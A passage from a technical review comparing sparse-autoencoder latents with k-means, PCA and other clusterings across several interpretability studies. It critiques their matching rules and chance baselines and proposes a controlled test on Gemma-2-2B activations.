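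High scores would also be hard to interpret. Two random lists of 100 tokens from 400,000 would share almost none, so a score of 0.3 is far above what random lists would give. But the nearest neighbours of a randomly chosen activation might match a latent just as well, which was also the concern about the judge test on the Qwen tree. Rumbelow doesn't report scores for randomly chosen activations or for a second SAE under the same rule, so it is unclear whether 6.7% is low for two dictionaries of this size.

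### Three years of posts about ChatGPT

Agreement looks much higher in a study of social media. *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (Dai, Garcia and colleagues, 2026) used an SAE to follow what people discussed on a Reddit forum between December 2022 and November 2025. An OpenAI text-embedding model turned each of 137,154 posts into one vector. The SAE had 128 latents, with four active per post.

To check that its findings didn't depend on the SAE, one study also ran k-means with 128 clusters and PCA with 64 principal components. It counted each component's positive and negative directions as separate features, so PCA also gave 128.

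| Method compared with the SAE | One-to-one matches | SAE latents in splits or merges | Latents only in the SAE | Features only in the other method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K-means | 83 | 39 | 6 | 10 |
| PCA | 76 | 42 | 10 | 8 |

So 65% of the latents had a one-to-one match among the clusters, and only 5% had no counterpart at all.

The matching compares features by the inputs that activate them. Each feature has one number for each post, and the similarity of two features is the cosine between their lists of numbers. For k-means, the number is minus the squared distance from the post to the centroid. To set a similarity threshold, Dai and colleagues shuffled each feature's numbers across the posts, which destroys any real relation between features, and used the Hungarian algorithm to pair the shuffled features. They repeated this and used a high percentile of the resulting similarities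 as the threshold.

They then linked every real pair whose similarity reached the threshold. They counted a latent and a cluster linked only to each other as a one-to-one match, and a feature linked to several in the other dictionary as a split or a merge. When several latents and several clusters formed one connected group, they used the Hungarian algorithm to choose the main pairs and counted the other links as splits or merges. Finally, they removed any split or merge link if both of its features had a stronger link elsewhere.

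Passing this threshold shows that two features are more closely related than chance, not that they are the same. Suppose two features are each active at equal strength on 4,286 posts, the average for the SAE's latents. After shuffling, they would share about 134 posts, for a cosine of 0.03. If they actually shared 214 posts, only 5% of each feature's posts, the cosine would be 0.05, which is about seven standard deviations above chance and would easily count as a link. Dai and colleagues report how many pairs matched but not how similar the pairs were.

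The PCA result makes this kind of weak agreement more plausible. Principal components must be perpendicular to one another, so there is little reason for each to correspond to a topic. They still produced 76 matches, only seven fewer than k-means. Dai and colleagues conclude that the posts have a stable structure that all three methods recover. That may be true of the main topics, but a lenient threshold would also give similar counts for PCA and k-means.

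In the k-means comparison, the cosine between a latent and a cluster can't be above zero, because a latent's strength is never negative and minus a squared distance is never positive. In the paper's general definition, a feature takes values between 0 and 1, so Dai and colleagues may have rescaled the distances, but their matching procedure doesn't include this step. Without rescaling, the shared threshold would favour rare latents. A latent active on 1% of posts has a cosine of about −0.1 with a cluster that is equally far from every post, while one active on 9% has a cosine of about −0.3.

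The two methods can also agree more easily on text embeddings than on a language model's internal activations. Each embedding summarises a whole post, and many posts have one main topic, which suits clustering. An SAE with four active latents per input is also fairly close to k-means, which is nearly an SAE with one active latent.

Agreement in label is a loose standard, but it may be enough for following a topic, as the study did. Its main finding was that posts about using ChatGPT for therapy or emotional support became more frequent after OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, and all three methods produced a feature for therapy.

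### Clusters of responses instead of activations

Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Spectroscopy*, compared SAE latents with clusters of a different kind of vector. They consider a slight change to the data distribution that makes one token more common after a particular text, and estimate how each part of the network would respond. Their parts are attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. The response of one head is its susceptibility:

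susceptibility = −Cov(φ, ℓ − L)

Here φ is a quantity measured on the head, ℓ is the network's loss on that token in that context, and L is its average loss on all text. The covariance is over many versions of the network whose weights are close to the trained ones. The susceptibility is positive if versions with a higher φ are unusually good at predicting the token.

Pythia-14M has 32 such numbers for each token. Two tokens are close together if the heads respond to them in similar ways, even if their activations differ. Gordon and colleagues linked each of 780,000 tokens to its nearest neighbours, searched for groups with few links to tokens outside the group, and found 510 clusters. An opening bracket in a function call and one in a multiple-choice question fall into different clusters, while the variable names "h", "u" and "y" share a cluster when they follow a multiplication sign.

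The comparison used SAEs for layers 2 to 4 of the larger Pythia-70M, each with 32,768 latents, because none were available for Pythia-14M. Up to 30 tokens were checked from each cluster. A latent counted as unusually active on a token if its activation was at least 0.1 and at least as high as the 90th percentile of its activations in a window of about 60 surrounding tokens. It matched the cluster if it was unusually active on at least 80% of the tokens checked. By this rule, 259 of the 510 clusters (50.8%) had a match.

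To check that the matches were specific, Gordon and colleagues applied the same test to tokens from 20 other clusters, chosen at random. Almost all the matching latents passed the test on fewer than 5% of these tokens. One latent passed it on 90% of the tokens in a cluster of "True" and "False" answers to maths questions, and on 0.2% of the tokens from the other clusters.

The 80% rule measures precision but not recall, so the medical cluster could match the latent for "in" perfectly. The baseline limits how broad a latent can be, but not by much. Suppose the clusters were all the same size. A latent active on 5% of the tokens in the other 509 clusters would then be active on as many tokens there as 25 clusters contain, and its F1 with the matching cluster would be at most about 0.07. At 0.2%, the rate for "True" and "False", F1 would be about 0.62. The baseline's 20 random clusters can also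 miss the most relevant comparisons. If a latent for opening brackets fits five other clusters, the baseline has about an 82% chance of including none of them.

The baseline also doesn't show how many matches to expect from an arbitrary grouping. Because there are 98,304 latents, grouping tokens by word might produce as many matches. Gordon and colleagues give another reason not to overinterpret the match rate. Several latents are usually active on one token, but the token belongs to at most one cluster, so a matched latent and cluster may reflect different patterns that both apply to the token.

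These very different measurements lead to recognisably similar patterns. But this is weak evidence about what clustering activations would find, because the clusters come from another network and from responses to hypothetical changes in the data.

### Labelled objects in photographs

In *Towards Open-Ended Visual Scientific Discovery with Sparse Autoencoders*, Beattie, Stevens and colleagues (2025) compared SAEs with 16,384 latents to k-means with 16,384 clusters. They trained both on the vision model DINOv3's activations for patches of ImageNet photographs, and tested them on ADE20K, a collection of photographs in which people have labelled the objects.

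A class of object counts as covered if ranking patches by the element that best identifies that class gives an average precision of at least 0.3, where 1 means that every patch with the object comes before every patch without it. Purity is the share of an element's 16 highest-scoring patches that contain the same object.

| Method | Unexplained variance | Elements per patch | Classes covered | Purity |
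|---|---|---|---|---|
| K-means | 51% | 1 | 2.6% | 0.795 |
| PCA | 29% | 256 | 7.9% | 0.612 |
| ReLU SAE | 17% | 379 | 26.4% | 0.748 |
| Matryoshka SAE | 59% | 6.5 | 40.5% | 0.808 |

At most 2.6% of the classes have a good element in both the k-means dictionary and an SAE. By this standard, the two methods found very different concepts, though they could still have found the same unlabelled properties.

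The clusters were fairly coherent but probably too small. Their purity was higher than the ReLU SAE's, although Beattie and colleagues write at one point that the SAE did better on this measure too. If people fill 2% of patches and the average cluster holds 1 in 16,384 of all patches, the person patches would fill about 330 average-sized clusters. If patches are scored only by whether they belong to a cluster, even a cluster containing nothing but people would need more than a quarter of all person patches to reach an average precision of 0.3. Using the same number of elements for both methods therefore puts k-means at a disadvantage when the labels are broad.

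The Matryoshka SAE covered about 15 times as many classes as k-means, although it used fewer than seven latents per patch and reconstructed the activations worse. Better reconstruction therefore can't explain the gap. The SAE's nested training requires its early latents to be general, which suits broad object classes.

An older comparison, *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (2023), favoured clustering. It scored directions in a vision network with an interpretability index, and k-means directions scored higher than those of a small SAE. The SAE was trained on only 50,000 activations, whereas Beattie and colleagues used 100 million patches. An interpretability score can also be high for a direction that is coherent but covers only a fragment of a concept, so the two studies' results needn't conflict.

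### Why the figures range from 6.7% to 65%

Much of the difference between the published figures comes from different definitions of a match. The table shows the results of several matching rules for the medical cluster of 100 tokens and the latent active on 1,000 tokens, with each treated as either on or off for a given token.

| Rule | Result for this pair | Match? |
|---|---|---|
| F1 of the complete sets above 0.5 | 0.18 | No |
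| F1 of the top 100 tokens above 0.5 (EP) | 0 to 1 | Only if enough of the cluster's tokens are among the latent's strongest |
| Cosine above that of shuffled pairs (Reddit posts) | 0.32 | Yes |
| Latent unusually active on 80% of the cluster (susceptibilities) | Up to 100% | Yes, if it is weaker on most nearby tokens |

The figures also count different things, since the 50.8% is a share of clusters and the 6.7% is a share of latents. Gordon and colleagues' 259 matches cover at most 0.26% of the 98,304 latents. That is almost the same as EP's result with 203 regions, where about 20% of regions but 0.28% of latents had a strong match.

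Dictionary size also affects how much the methods' concepts overlap. With 128 features for a forum about one product, every method has to use most of its dictionary for common topics. Larger dictionaries have room for rare concepts, and even SAEs that differ only in their random seed have fewer of those in common.

The studies also use very different controls for chance: shuffled posts, random clusters, or none at all. None of the studies shows how well an arbitrary division of the same vectors would match an SAE.

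### A test that could settle the question

A decisive test would apply both methods to the same activations. Layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B would be convenient because researchers have already built EP dictionaries and SAEs for it. Both methods should use the same training tokens and centring, and leave out the few tokens with massive activations. Each should produce dictionaries of several sizes, such as 1,024 and 16,384 elements, with the EP threshold adjusted to approximate these sizes.

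The scoring needs many new tokens. With 16,384 clusters, an average of 100 members per cluster requires about 1.6 million tokens. Ten million would be safer, since many clusters and latents are much rarer than average. Precision and recall should be reported separately to distinguish a cluster that lies inside a broad latent from a cluster and a latent that are unrelated.

Repeated runs would set the ceiling. Five SAEs with different seeds, five runs of k-means and five EP stream orders would show how well each method matches itself. For the floor, a researcher could choose 16,384 activations at random and assign every token to the nearest. The result for one SAE's latents is then

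relative agreement = (matched by clusters − matched by random regions) / (matched by a second SAE − matched by random regions)

If clusters match 25% of the latents, random regions match 10% and a second SAE matches 40%, the relative agreement is (25 − 10)/(40 − 10), or 0.5. The same calculation should also be done starting from the clusters, with a second clustering in place of the second SAE. Grouping tokens by word would also be a useful baseline, because two methods can agree just because both sort tokens into words. An SAE with a frozen random encoder would show how much of the agreement depends on what the SAE learned.

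Rumbelow compared EP dictionaries for Gemma and Llama using shared prompts, with randomly paired prompts as a control. For each Gemma region, Rumbelow took the prompt behind its exemplar, found the Llama region containing that prompt, and then found the Gemma region containing the Llama region's own exemplar prompt. At the layers that best separated harmful from harmless prompts, these steps led back to the starting region for 25 of the 37 Gemma regions made up only of harmful prompts, compared with about three when the prompts were paired at random. A comparison of EP with an SAE could use shared inputs similarly.

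One-to-one matching would still miss concepts that the methods divide differently. In the example with colours and languages, no latent has an F1 above 0.67 with the red French cluster, but the red and French latents are active together on exactly the members of that cluster. Similarly, the French latent is active on exactly the members of two clusters combined. The test should therefore look for clusters that match combinations of latents, and for latents that match unions of clusters.

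A search over combinations of latents needs strict controls because a dictionary of 16,384 latents has about 134 million pairs, and some could match a cluster by chance. The researcher should choose combinations on half of the tokens, score them on the other half, and run the same search for the random regions. If single latents rarely match clusters but combinations match clusters far better than they match random regions, the two methods have found much the same information and divided it differently.

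To test whether the labels agree, researchers could have a language model describe each feature or cluster from a random sample of its inputs, with the method that produced it hidden. A separate judge would then use the descriptions to predict which new tokens belong to each feature or cluster. This avoids counting two of them as the same just because their descriptions are equally vague.

The latents and clusters without a match are the most interesting to intervene on. A researcher could delete latents that no cluster or combination of clusters matches, and compare the effect on the network's predictions with the effect of deleting matched latents of similar frequency and strength. A similar test for clustering would be to remove the difference between an unmatched cluster's centroid and its neighbours' centroids. If these deletions change the predictions in a way that fits the description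 of the latent or cluster, one method has found something the network uses that the other missed.
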